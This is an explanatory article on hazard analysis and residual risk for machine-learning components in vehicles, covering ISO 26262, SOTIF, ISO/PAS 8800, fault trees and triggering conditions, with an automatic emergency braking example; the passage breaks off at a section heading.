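# Hazard Analysis and Residual Risk for Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

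## Hazards, risk and why learned components are hard to analyse

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers look for ways a machine could hurt someone, preferably before anyone is hurt. Its methods come from the aerospace, nuclear and military industries, where they were developed for machines whose designers had written down what each part should do. Many machines now also contain *learned components*, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A learned component can contribute to a fatal accident even when all the machine's hardware and code work as built. Engineers have to find such hazards with methods designed mostly to find broken parts, and then decide whether the risk they cannot remove is small enough to accept.

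### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report, adapts it. *Harm* is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a reactor meltdown and a car crash can be compared on one scale. *Risk treatment* means choosing and using measures to avoid, reduce, share or accept a risk. A carmaker might switch a feature off at night, add a sensor, buy insurance, or accept the risk. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment, though standards and laws differ on what the term covers.

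No machine has zero residual risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The answer depends on the setting. An air force will tolerate risks in an aircraft that an airline would not tolerate in the same model, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than either. The tolerable level can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight every day would on average fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

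Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes by itself when a collision is near. In this example, a neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians in the camera images, and a brake controller acts on the network's output. The car has two *hazardous behaviours*, meaning things the whole vehicle does that can lead to harm. It can brake when no collision is near, and the driver behind may run into it. It can also brake late or not at all, and hit the vehicle or pedestrian in front.

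*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a full safety analysis of a very similar system, SMIRK, which brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. A radar finds objects and estimates the time to collision. When that time drops below four seconds, a neural network classifies the object in the camera image as a pedestrian or not, and a further check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the network finds a pedestrian and the image passes the check, the car brakes at full power. The team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing, or "ghost braking", can also kill people. The team rated it as somewhat less severe than a missed pedestrian but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

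### Functional safety and integrity levels

*Functional safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software faults. Its parent standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies across industries. Engineers estimate the risk a machine poses without protection, decide how much risk is tolerable, and build protection in proportion to the difference. A safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, specifies how dependable the protection must be. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 4 requires fewer than $10^{-8}$. Traffic lights might need SIL 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls might need SIL 4.

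ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation, since unwanted acceleration on an empty road is a different matter from the same thing at a crossing full of people. They then rate each pair on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones);
- exposure, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), for how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation;
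- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), for how well the driver or someone nearby can avert the harm.

The ratings lead to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A comes QM, for "quality management", which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. The standard gives the result as a lookup matrix, which Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, reproduce. Every cell of it, from class 1 upwards, fits a simple sum:

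$$S + E + C = 7 \to \text{A}, \quad 8 \to \text{B}, \quad 9 \to \text{C}, \quad 10 \to \text{D}$$

A sum below 7 is QM. Suppose a team rates unnecessary braking on a busy road as S2, E4 and C3. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C, and the team must design with matching rigour, for example by adding redundant components or an independent monitor. One step on any scale counts as much as one step on any other, so a better driver can offset a worse crash in the rating. Becker and colleagues found this when they applied the process to a generic city bus. Harm to pedestrians was more severe and more likely than with cars, but the driver's training offset most of the difference. For the bus's AEB, they assigned ASIL C both to preventing excessive braking and to preventing a loss of braking. For cars, they cite industry guidance, SAE J2980, which gives a range of B to C for excessive braking and QM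 to D for insufficient braking.

These levels depend on judgement, and the judgements about controllability and exposure seem unreliable for AEB. ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is fit to drive, which makes a missed pedestrian controllable, but AEB is most useful in the seconds when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian. Exposure also depends on how finely the analyst divides the situations. A pedestrian in dark clothes, at dusk, on a wet road, just past a bend, is a rare combination, and a team that rates each such combination separately will rate them all as rare. Becker and colleagues warn against over-detailed situations for this reason. The warning matters more for a neural network than for a brake valve, because networks tend to fail on unusual combinations.

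### FMEA and fault trees

An integrity level sets how much effort a hazard requires. Engineers have long used two methods that work in opposite directions to find out how the hazard could arise.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst takes a list of components and their functions, and asks of each one how it could fail, what might cause that, and what the whole system would then do. Out comes a table with a row for each failure mode. Many teams score each row for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to rank the rows; on five-point scales the product runs from 1 to 125. A row for the radar in the AEB car might look like this, with invented scores:

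| Component and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the car | Severity × probability × detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front radar: measures distance to the object ahead | Repeats an old reading | Software fault in the radar unit | Brakes late | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | Brake controller rejects readings with an old time stamp |

*Fault tree analysis* starts from an accident or other undesired "top event" and searches for all the realistic ways it could occur, as described in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The tree joins faults through AND gates, where every input must happen, and OR gates, where one is enough. It yields the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that suffice for the top event. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes. With failure rates for the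 basic events, the tree also yields the probability of the top event. For independent events with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, an AND gate gives $p_1 p_2$, and an OR gate gives $p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2$. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods for years, and turned to fault trees and probabilities after the Challenger accident.

A fault tree is useful for analysing a design like SMIRK's, in which the car brakes only if the radar finds an object *and* the network classifies it as a pedestrian. For the top event "no braking for a pedestrian", the radar and the network sit under an OR gate because a miss by either is enough. For "braking for a traffic cone", the mistakes sit under an AND gate because the network has to misclassify the cone and the check for unfamiliar images has to let it through. The arrangement that protects against unnecessary braking also makes the network a single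 point of failure for missed pedestrians. An engineer can see this from the tree without knowing anything about neural networks. However, the tree doesn't provide a credible failure probability for the network or show what causes its failures.

### Where learned components strain these methods

In an FMEA of a pedestrian-detection network, it is easy to list a missed pedestrian as a failure mode but hard to identify the cause. In conventional software, the analyst would look for a departure from the specification, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a pedestrian. The National Academies describe a learned component's set of training examples as its specification. That set can never cover every possible input, so safety rests on the hope that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. Requirements for such a component are mostly performance figures.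 For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues required that the network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and that false detections stay at or below 0.1% per image within 80 metres. These figures limit the error rate without specifying which pedestrians the network may miss.

A learned component can also cause harm when nothing has broken. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to make the errors on the training data small, but it rarely eliminates them, and even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to be right about new images. When it misses a pedestrian, it performs the same arithmetic, on the same working hardware, as when it finds one. Becker and colleagues say that functional safety deals with failures, and that safe operation when nothing has failed falls outside ISO 26262. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. It calls the weakness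 in the system a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. Conventional software can also meet its specification and still hurt someone if the specification is wrong, but an engineer can read the specification and the code, and has some hope of spotting the mistake.

Engineers cannot tell from a large network's parameters that it has not learned to recognise cyclists with trailers, for example. A network may also reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. In a fault tree, the network therefore tends to remain what reliability engineers call an undeveloped event, a leaf whose causes nobody has analysed. The National Academies report that formal methods, which use mathematical proof, cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale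 to large networks, so verification depends on testing.

Testing has its own weakness, which is that a test score belongs to a particular mix of cases. Here is a made-up example. A test set holds 10,000 images of pedestrians, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 show people in dark clothes at night. The network finds 98% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the others:

$$\frac{0.98 \times 9{,}900 + 0.40 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 97.4\%$$

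The network misses 2.6% of people overall, which would meet a 7% limit, but it misses more than half of those most likely to need it. If the car is sold in a region where dark winter evenings make the hard cases a fifth of the total, the detection rate drops to $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 86.4\%$, and the same network fails the requirement.

Training makes this worse, because minimising average error favours accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. The National Academies count a change in the mix of cases as one of three sources of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training data and the data the component receives in use. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital with very different patients. Shift also arises when the training data has gaps, and when engineers train on simulated scenes because real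 ones are too rare or dangerous to collect.

The National Academies compare the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a common expectation for safety-critical systems. The best accuracy is 97.0%, while the expected error rate is $10^{-9}$. The comparison is rough because a benchmark counts mistakes per image, most of which would be harmless on ImageNet, whereas integrity targets count dangerous failures per hour. A car also captures more than one image of a pedestrian. If misses were independent from image to image, a network that misses 7% of pedestrians would miss the same one five times in a row with probability $0.07^5$, or about two in a million. But images a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian against the same background, so misses come in runs and the true probability is surely much higher. Borg and colleagues set a requirement on single images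 and also require that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.

The committee's conclusion holds despite these minor objections. As of the end of 2024, it judged that existing machine-learning methods could not close the gap alone, so the rest of the system must help, for instance with radar, lidar (laser ranging), or a network that can reliably indicate when its output is uncertain. It also wants developers to stop training and testing against a single average. Instead, they would split the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and gather enough data to meet it, while a separate team collects the test data. This would have caught the dark coats in the example above if someone had listed them. For conditions nobody lists,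 the committee asks for detectors of novel inputs. It concedes that their reliability depends on the novel inputs used in testing being similar to those encountered on the road, which engineers cannot check before release.

For the AEB car, engineers first find the hazards, including those that can occur when no part has failed. They trace each hazard to its causes, which may lie in the data, the training, or the way the car and driver share control. They reduce the risk by changing the network or, just as often, what surrounds it, and then estimate the risk that remains. Someone then decides whether that risk is acceptable. Because the roads will eventually differ from the training data, the team has to keep revising the estimate after release, and sometimes the decision too.

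## How SOTIF finds hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when every part works as built. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A team applying it to automatic emergency braking starts with something dangerous the car might do, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and works back to the weakness in the design and the road conditions that expose it. The team then changes the design or argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

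### Origin and scope

The SOTIF standard grew out of a revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), it became clear during the revision that an approach built around failures needed a complement, and a working group formed to write one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a provisional specification in January 2019, aimed mainly at emergency braking and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2, where the driver still has to watch the road (ISO, 2019). The full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), followed in June 2022. It covers every level of automation, up to cars that need no driver, and adds a clause on the period after sale. A second edition has been a working draft since July 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. ISO's *Earth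 moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft, applies the approach to construction machines.

ISO 21448 covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. Its exclusions include faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and injuries from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. ISO does not intend it for airbags or stability control, which already have trusted test methods. Machine learning is within its scope. The introduction names it, and a table that assigns causes of accidents to standards lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448 alone.

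ISO 26262 already covers design mistakes, which could include a network's failure to detect pedestrians, and ISO (2022) concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. A second standard exists because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. If a network misses 5% of pedestrians and its requirements allow 7%, it meets those requirements, so there is no departure for ISO 26262 to address.

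### From triggering condition to harm

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, such as a missing rule for how the car should treat an uncommon road sign, or in the performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view on bends. The weakness has no effect on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a bend, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the two cars collide.

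When a trigger activates a weakness in one element, that element produces an *output insufficiency*. For example, the network fails to detect a pedestrian. Whether the whole car then behaves hazardously depends on the rest of the design. ISO distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which can cause hazardous behavior by itself, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. In a design like SMIRK's, the network's tendency to miss dark figures is a single-point insufficiency, and the weaknesses that make the car brake for a traffic cone are multiple-point ones.

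Suppose the AEB car hits a pedestrian on a November evening. This invented example traces the chain backwards:

| Link in the chain | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harm | The car injures a pedestrian who is crossing the road |
| Lack of control | The driver is reading a message and brakes too late |
| Hazard | The car is closing on a person at full speed |
| Hazardous behaviour | The AEB does not brake |
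| Output insufficiency | The network reports no pedestrian |
| Performance insufficiency | The network often misses dark figures against dark backgrounds |
| Insufficiency of specification | The data requirements set no minimum number of images taken at dusk |
| Triggering condition | Dusk, a dark coat, and a hedge behind the pedestrian |

The last row is a guess until somebody tests it. ISO calls such a guess a "potential triggering condition". *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a way to test one. Engineers simulate the same scenario with and without the suspected condition, compare the results, and look for the threshold at which the condition starts to matter. For the pedestrian, they would dim the light in steps, then repeat the runs with a pale coat and again without the hedge. Without those repeat runs, they might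 blame the dusk for a miss that the hedge mostly caused.

The table includes the driver's phone because ISO takes reasonably foreseeable misuse into account. Reading a message is *indirect misuse* because it stopped the driver from braking but didn't cause the network to miss the pedestrian. *Direct misuse* can itself be a trigger. ISO's example is a driver who switches on a motorway function in a town, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. With AEB, it might be a driver who ties a kayak to the roof so that the bow hangs in front of the camera. ISO notes that overconfidence in the system can lead to misuse, which seems likely with AEB because drivers rarely see it fail.

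A carmaker can add a camera that watches the driver, but that camera has insufficiencies and triggers of its own. In ISO's example, harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that defeats the driver-monitoring camera, and a condition that defeats the car's view of the road. The probabilities of these three can't simply be multiplied, because they can share a cause. A low sun can dazzle the forward camera and also make the driver put on sunglasses, which may hide their eyes from the driver-monitoring camera.

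### Deciding which behaviours to analyse

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's nine normative clauses, numbered 5 to 13. Under clause 5, the team specifies the function, its architecture, known limits and countermeasures. For AEB, this would include the speed range, the kinds of road user it should detect, and what the driver has to do. If the detector is a neural network, the specification also includes its training set.

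Under clause 6 the team lists hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle and the hazards each could cause. For each hazard, the team asks whether people can generally control it and whether it is generally harmless. If the answer to at least one question is yes for every hazard that a behaviour can cause, the behaviour drops out of the analysis. In the classes of ISO 26262, a behaviour stays in if at least one of its hazards has

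$$S > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad C > 0$$

Betschinske and colleagues apply the rule to needless automatic emergency braking, which can make occupants fall or cause a rear-end collision. Rear-end collisions are neither generally controllable nor harmless, so needless braking stays in the analysis. The team then sets an acceptance criterion for it, the level at which the remaining risk counts as not unreasonable. The search for hazards also extends beyond the operational design domain, so a team can't dismiss a behaviour because it happens only where the system isn't meant to run.

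Missed pedestrians are a harder case. A team that assumes an attentive driver could rate the hazard C0 (controllable in general), which would remove it from the analysis before anyone had considered dusk or dark coats. The SMIRK team rated it highly controllable, which is close to C0. ISO's worked AEB example, in an annex, deals with needless braking, so a team that copies it won't be prompted to look at misses. The best defence against dropping the hazard is a note to ISO's definition of SOTIF, under which teams consider foreseeable indirect misuse together with the hazardous behaviour. Looking at a phone while driving is highly foreseeable misuse, and a team that includes it could not honestly rate the missed pedestrian C0.

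### Components rated as not safety-relevant

The SOTIF screening rule does not use exposure, the third scale of ISO 26262. The ASIL matrix has 36 cells in which severity, exposure and controllability are all above zero, and half of them are rated QM, the class below ASIL A. Under the SOTIF rule, a hazard in any of the 36 cells needs further work, including those rated QM.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers often overlook this. They describe a common belief that a component rated QM has nothing to do with safety and needs no SOTIF analysis. Perception networks in driver-assistance systems often have that rating, on the assumption that the driver will step in.

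Their worked case is a feature that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception system decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and the system wrongly places it on the motorway. The feature offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. The team rated the hazard S2, E2 and C2. These add up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so the rating is QM. The SOTIF analysis still requires the team to assess the residual risk, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. A cause tree then shows how a flaw in what the network learned could contribute to the collision.

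Abbaspour and colleagues refer to case studies but work through only this one, and the accident in it is hypothetical. They assume, for the sake of discussion, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and from this they derive a requirement for several different kinds of sensing. They did not measure how often the system misjudges the road. Their case shows that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard, which already follows from the two rules, but it does not indicate how many QM components are dangerous.

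The case is more useful for showing how much the QM rating depended on low exposure. With high exposure (E4), the same hazard would have been rated ASIL B. The team justified the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. But Abbaspour and colleagues themselves point out that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. Drivers are also likely to trust the car when it offers the feature.

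### Searching for triggers and changing the design

Most of SOTIF's practical value comes from the search described in Clause 7. The team looks for potential insufficiencies and for conditions that might trigger them. It can start with a known weakness of cameras and look for the weather that exposes it, or start with a list of weather conditions and look for the weaknesses they might reveal. ISO recommends a range of methods, including examining the requirements, the operational design domain, the limits of each parameter, the links between modules, and experience from the field. An annex covers STPA, a method for finding unsafe control.

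Conrad and Schildbach tried several of these methods on a planner, the module that chooses the car's path, for German motorways. The planner is a conventional optimisation program that plans six seconds ahead. They found at least 19 triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies, none of which involved a broken part. In traffic jams, German drivers move aside to form a lane for ambulances, but the planner had no provision for this. An FMEA that went through the planner's functions one by one might have missed that problem. The operational design domain specified that all vehicles drive forwards only, but police vehicles may reverse in a jam, and drivers occasionally go the wrong way. On stretches without a speed limit, a car can be going too fast to stop in time when the end of a queue comes within the six-second horizon.

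Conrad and Schildbach also found a case that does not fit the causal chain well. The optimiser in their planner can fail for numerical reasons to find a path even though a safe one may exist, and they know of no specific condition that triggers this. This was one item among many for their planner, but it may be closer to the normal case for a neural network. Engineers can see that the network missed a pedestrian in one image and found the same pedestrian in the next, yet be unable to name a condition that distinguishes the two images.

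Teams often organise potential triggers as a tree. The tree in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) starts with broad categories such as environmental conditions, which divide into weather and illumination. Weather divides into rain, snow and fog, and each of those into light, medium and heavy. The tree helps a team choose test conditions systematically. It also encourages people to test one branch at a time, although the hazard to the pedestrian at dusk arose from a combination of dim light, a coat and a hedge.

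Clause 7 ends with a judgement on whether the system's response to each trigger is acceptable. If it isn't, the team moves to clause 8 and changes the function. ISO groups the measures under four headings, which for the AEB car might work out as follows:

- system modification, such as an infrared camera or more training images taken at dusk;
- functional restrictions, such as a lower top speed for the feature in the dark;
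- handing over authority to the driver, which helps little when the collision is two seconds away;
- measures against misuse, such as a warning when the driver looks down.

The team then updates the specification and starts again at clause 5. With a learned component, the second round should be as thorough as the first. Retraining a network on dusk images changes parameters throughout the network, so it may start to miss pedestrians it used to detect at noon. In hand-written code, a programmer who changes the rule for fog can usually show that the rule for rain still works as before.

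### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The numbering below follows *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), and the examples are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in a pale coat at noon | Area 2: a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, after the team has found the weakness |
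| Unknown | Area 4: a pedestrian in a carnival costume, whom the network would detect, though nobody has checked | Area 3: a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, whom the network would miss, though nobody has thought of it |

The activities are meant to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. When a search or test drive finds a new hazardous scenario, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and it moves to area 1 once a modification deals with it. A good search therefore lengthens the list of known hazards in the short run, and managers should probably worry more about a team whose list stops growing early. Clause 10 of the standard covers the evaluation of known scenarios, and clause 11 covers the evaluation of unknown ones.

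Area 3 matters for any complex system, but most of all for a learned component. Someone reviewing ordinary code can notice that it has no branch for a reversing vehicle, and so identify the scenario without running a test. A network has no such branches, so its weaknesses are found mainly through testing. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown, unsafe area. The area is not limited to such inputs, because a network can also miss a pedestrian in a scene much like thousands it has seen in training, which the team would have placed in area 1.

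Ordinary scenarios can also be unknown. The team may know that people wear dark coats in winter without knowing that the network fails on people wearing them. For a learned component, scenarios fall into area 3 as much because the team does not know how the network behaves as because it does not know what happens on the road.

### What the standard leaves open

SOTIF's scope includes machine learning, but little of its material is specific to it. The provisional specification (ISO, 2019) had an annex of about two pages on "off-line training". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found that it presented a training process without specific criteria or policies for safe design. The draft of the full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), had about six pages on the subject in Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning".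 Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists the same annex for the published version. Annex D is "informative", which means it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

Under SOTIF's binding clauses, the team must look for a neural network's insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, just as it would for a radar. The machine-learning entry in ISO's checklist for planning algorithms covers known insufficiencies of the specification, which are easier to deal with than unknown ones. In 2024, ISO published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, to address errors in data and training.

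Users of the standard must also make the central judgement of whether a risk is unreasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts" and sets no numerical limit. That is sensible for a document that applies in many countries, but it allows two competent teams to follow every clause and reach different conclusions about the same car.

Patel and colleagues searched for papers on SOTIF, found 1,014 results, and kept 51 published between 2018 and 2023, although their exclusion counts leave 52. They found four recurring challenges: unknown scenarios, human factors, the limits of sensors, and the complexity of the systems. They also found that researchers have paid little attention to how drivers behave with these systems, and that there are no unified criteria for judging whether a SOTIF measure works. Many of the methods they reviewed had not been tried on real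 roads, and one for emergency braking was based on a single use case.

The second gap is more serious, because without shared criteria nobody can say which of the proposed methods finds the most hazards. The first gap may exist partly because the search required the phrase "Automated Driving System". Papers on driver assistance, where the human matters most, often use other terms. The review also covers only what researchers have proposed, so it contains no evidence on whether cars developed under ISO 21448 crash less often.

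### Whether a list of triggers can be complete

A team that has worked through clause 7 has a list of triggering conditions, but the list may be incomplete. Adee, Gansch and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, tested an expert list in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). They point out that ISO's list of scenario factors is not exhaustive and that the standard has no concrete method for discovering new triggering conditions.

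Two experts began by listing what might make a neural network miss vehicles in lidar data, including occlusion, reflections, weather, lighting, and vehicles only partly in view. The team built these into a Bayesian network, a model of how each condition changes the probability of the others and of a miss, and fitted it to recordings, mostly from European motorways. The model then gave the probability of each vehicle's observed outcome in a separate set of test data. The team flagged a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes were among the rarest 5%. A cluster of these rare outcomes in one scene suggests that the experts left out a factor that matters there.

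On average this flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. Of the scenes flagged for surprising misses, the experts could name a possible new trigger in 33 and found none in 29. The candidates included traffic density, vehicle dimensions, and cars loaded on a trailer. When the team added traffic density to the model, the number of flagged scenes fell by about a quarter, and the experts accepted traffic density as a trigger. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving made the model worse, so they rejected it. They could not decide about town driving, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns.

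The experts had overlooked a condition as ordinary as heavy traffic, which is reason to doubt lists that nobody has checked against data. But the check can find only triggers that occur in the recordings and that the experts recognise. Adee and colleagues stress that the 29 unexplained scenes may contain triggers too. They accept that the model might still be incomplete after many rounds, and that traffic density could be a proxy for a third factor nobody has identified.

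Simulation can produce scenarios that no recording contains. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents generate layouts, a game engine runs them, and any layout that makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary counts as a newly discovered area 3 scenario. The layouts are built from symbols for features such as clutter, occlusion and narrow passages, so the method suits triggers that depend on where objects are. It would probably miss triggers that depend on light and texture, such as a dark coat in front of a dark hedge.

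Suppose a team has settled on ten conditions with four levels each. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations. The team could instead cover every pair of settings. There are 720 pairs and each test covers 45 of them, so this is quite feasible. The hazard involving the pedestrian at dusk required three conditions together, and there are 7,680 such triples. With enough simulation, a team can cover those as well and truthfully report that its list is complete for all combinations of three settings.

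Such a result is complete only for the ten conditions the team chose. If the team left out traffic density, combining the other conditions or dividing them into finer levels will not add it. New conditions also keep appearing, such as electric scooters, which few people would have listed fifteen years ago. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes real-world triggers as infinite in number and impossible to cover manually. *CUBICS* (August 2026), a review of scenario-based methods for automated driving, still counted rare and unknown scenarios among the unsolved problems.

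A team cannot show that its list of triggers is complete, even if it can show that each trigger belongs there. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires a separate argument that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, so the standard does not depend on a complete list. To make that argument, the team has to drive the car in traffic it did not set up and count how often the car does something dangerous that nobody had predicted.

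## How errors in data and training are traced to unsafe output

When a network misses pedestrians at dusk, the cause may lie in the images, the labels, the training run or the chip in the car, and each needs a different repair. The causal chain in ISO 21448 goes back as far as the network's weakness, with little on where that weakness came from. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends the chain into the data and the training. Engineers can follow the extended chain forwards from mistakes in the pipeline with an FMEA of the training process, or backwards from a crash with a method called MoSAFE. Neither method can follow the chain through the trained network itself, which leaves a gap between the two analyses.

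### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which can be issued faster than a full standard. It contains no hazard analysis of its own, so a development team takes its hazards and vehicle-level requirements from work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF), and uses ISO/PAS 8800 once a safety requirement is assigned to a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some components that ISO 21448 excludes because they don't interpret the car's surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

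ISO distinguishes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In the AEB car all three could look the same from outside, because in each case the network reports no pedestrian:

- Output insufficiency: the network runs as trained, but it misses a dark coat in front of a dark hedge because it learned too little about such scenes.
- Systematic error: a developer made a mistake that every car inherits. For example, the car's software might swap the red and blue channels of each image, which the training software did not do.
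- Random hardware error: a memory cell in one car flips and changes one of the network's parameters.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. The adapted parts, as listed in ISO's August 2024 draft, deal with system development, software development and supporting processes. The standard also extends SOTIF to address output insufficiencies, adding a causal model of how they arise inside the AI system.

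Labelling mistakes don't clearly belong to either functional safety or SOTIF. An annotator who overlooks pedestrians makes a development mistake that affects every car, but the network runs exactly as trained, and engineers observe an output insufficiency. This is a good reason to cover both in one document. A company with separate functional-safety and SOTIF teams could easily end up with nobody checking the labels.

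### From the vehicle's requirements to the network's

"The car must not hit a pedestrian who is crossing the road" gives the network's developers nothing to train or test against. They have to refine it into measurable properties of the network. Suppose the car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to react, and then brakes at a rate $a$. The network has to find the pedestrian at a distance of at least

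$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, given a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s². If the network can recognise people from 40 metres, the car covers the remaining 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, and a camera running at ten images a second takes 15 images in that time. A testable requirement might then be that the network finds the pedestrian in at least three consecutive images out of the 15, in 99.99% of approaches. These figures are invented, but the steps resemble those in the requirements clause of ISO/PAS 8800, which includes defining the input space, limiting how often output insufficiencies may occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

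The input space is the whole range of images the network might receive in use, and a requirement seldom holds equally well on all of it. Suppose the network meets the 99.99% figure in daylight but not below a certain light level. The vehicle team is responsible for the hazard analysis, so the component team can't judge what this means for safety and has to report that the requirement holds on only part of the input space. The vehicle team could then do things the component team can't, such as adding an infrared camera or limiting the night-time function to speeds up to 30 km/h. At that speed the formula gives 8.5 metres, so a network that recognises dark figures only from 15 metres might still be good enough. If the component team had reported only an average over all light levels, the vehicle team would not have known that it needed to consider these changes.

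Many output insufficiencies start in the data, so ISO/PAS 8800 defines a life cycle for datasets, with steps much like those for software. For the AEB car, the team might start with a dataset safety analysis, working out how flaws in the data could lead to a missed pedestrian, and find a shortage of dusk scenes. It then writes a requirement for at least 5,000 approaches at dusk, a third of them with people in dark clothes. In the design step it decides which towns, months and cameras will supply them, and in the implementation step it collects and labels the recordings. Verification checks the dataset against the written requirement, mostly by counting, and validation checks whether the dataset suits its purpose. A dataset with 5,000 dusk approaches could pass verification but fail validation because they all come from one town with good street lighting. Maintenance continues after validation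 because the roads change.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how well a network has to perform. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. Each team therefore has to construct its own argument that its network is safe enough. This seems right given the state of the field, but it means that a buyer who hears that a detector conforms to the document learns something about how the team worked and very little about how many pedestrians the detector misses. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved the document to stage 90.92, which means it needs revision.

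### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

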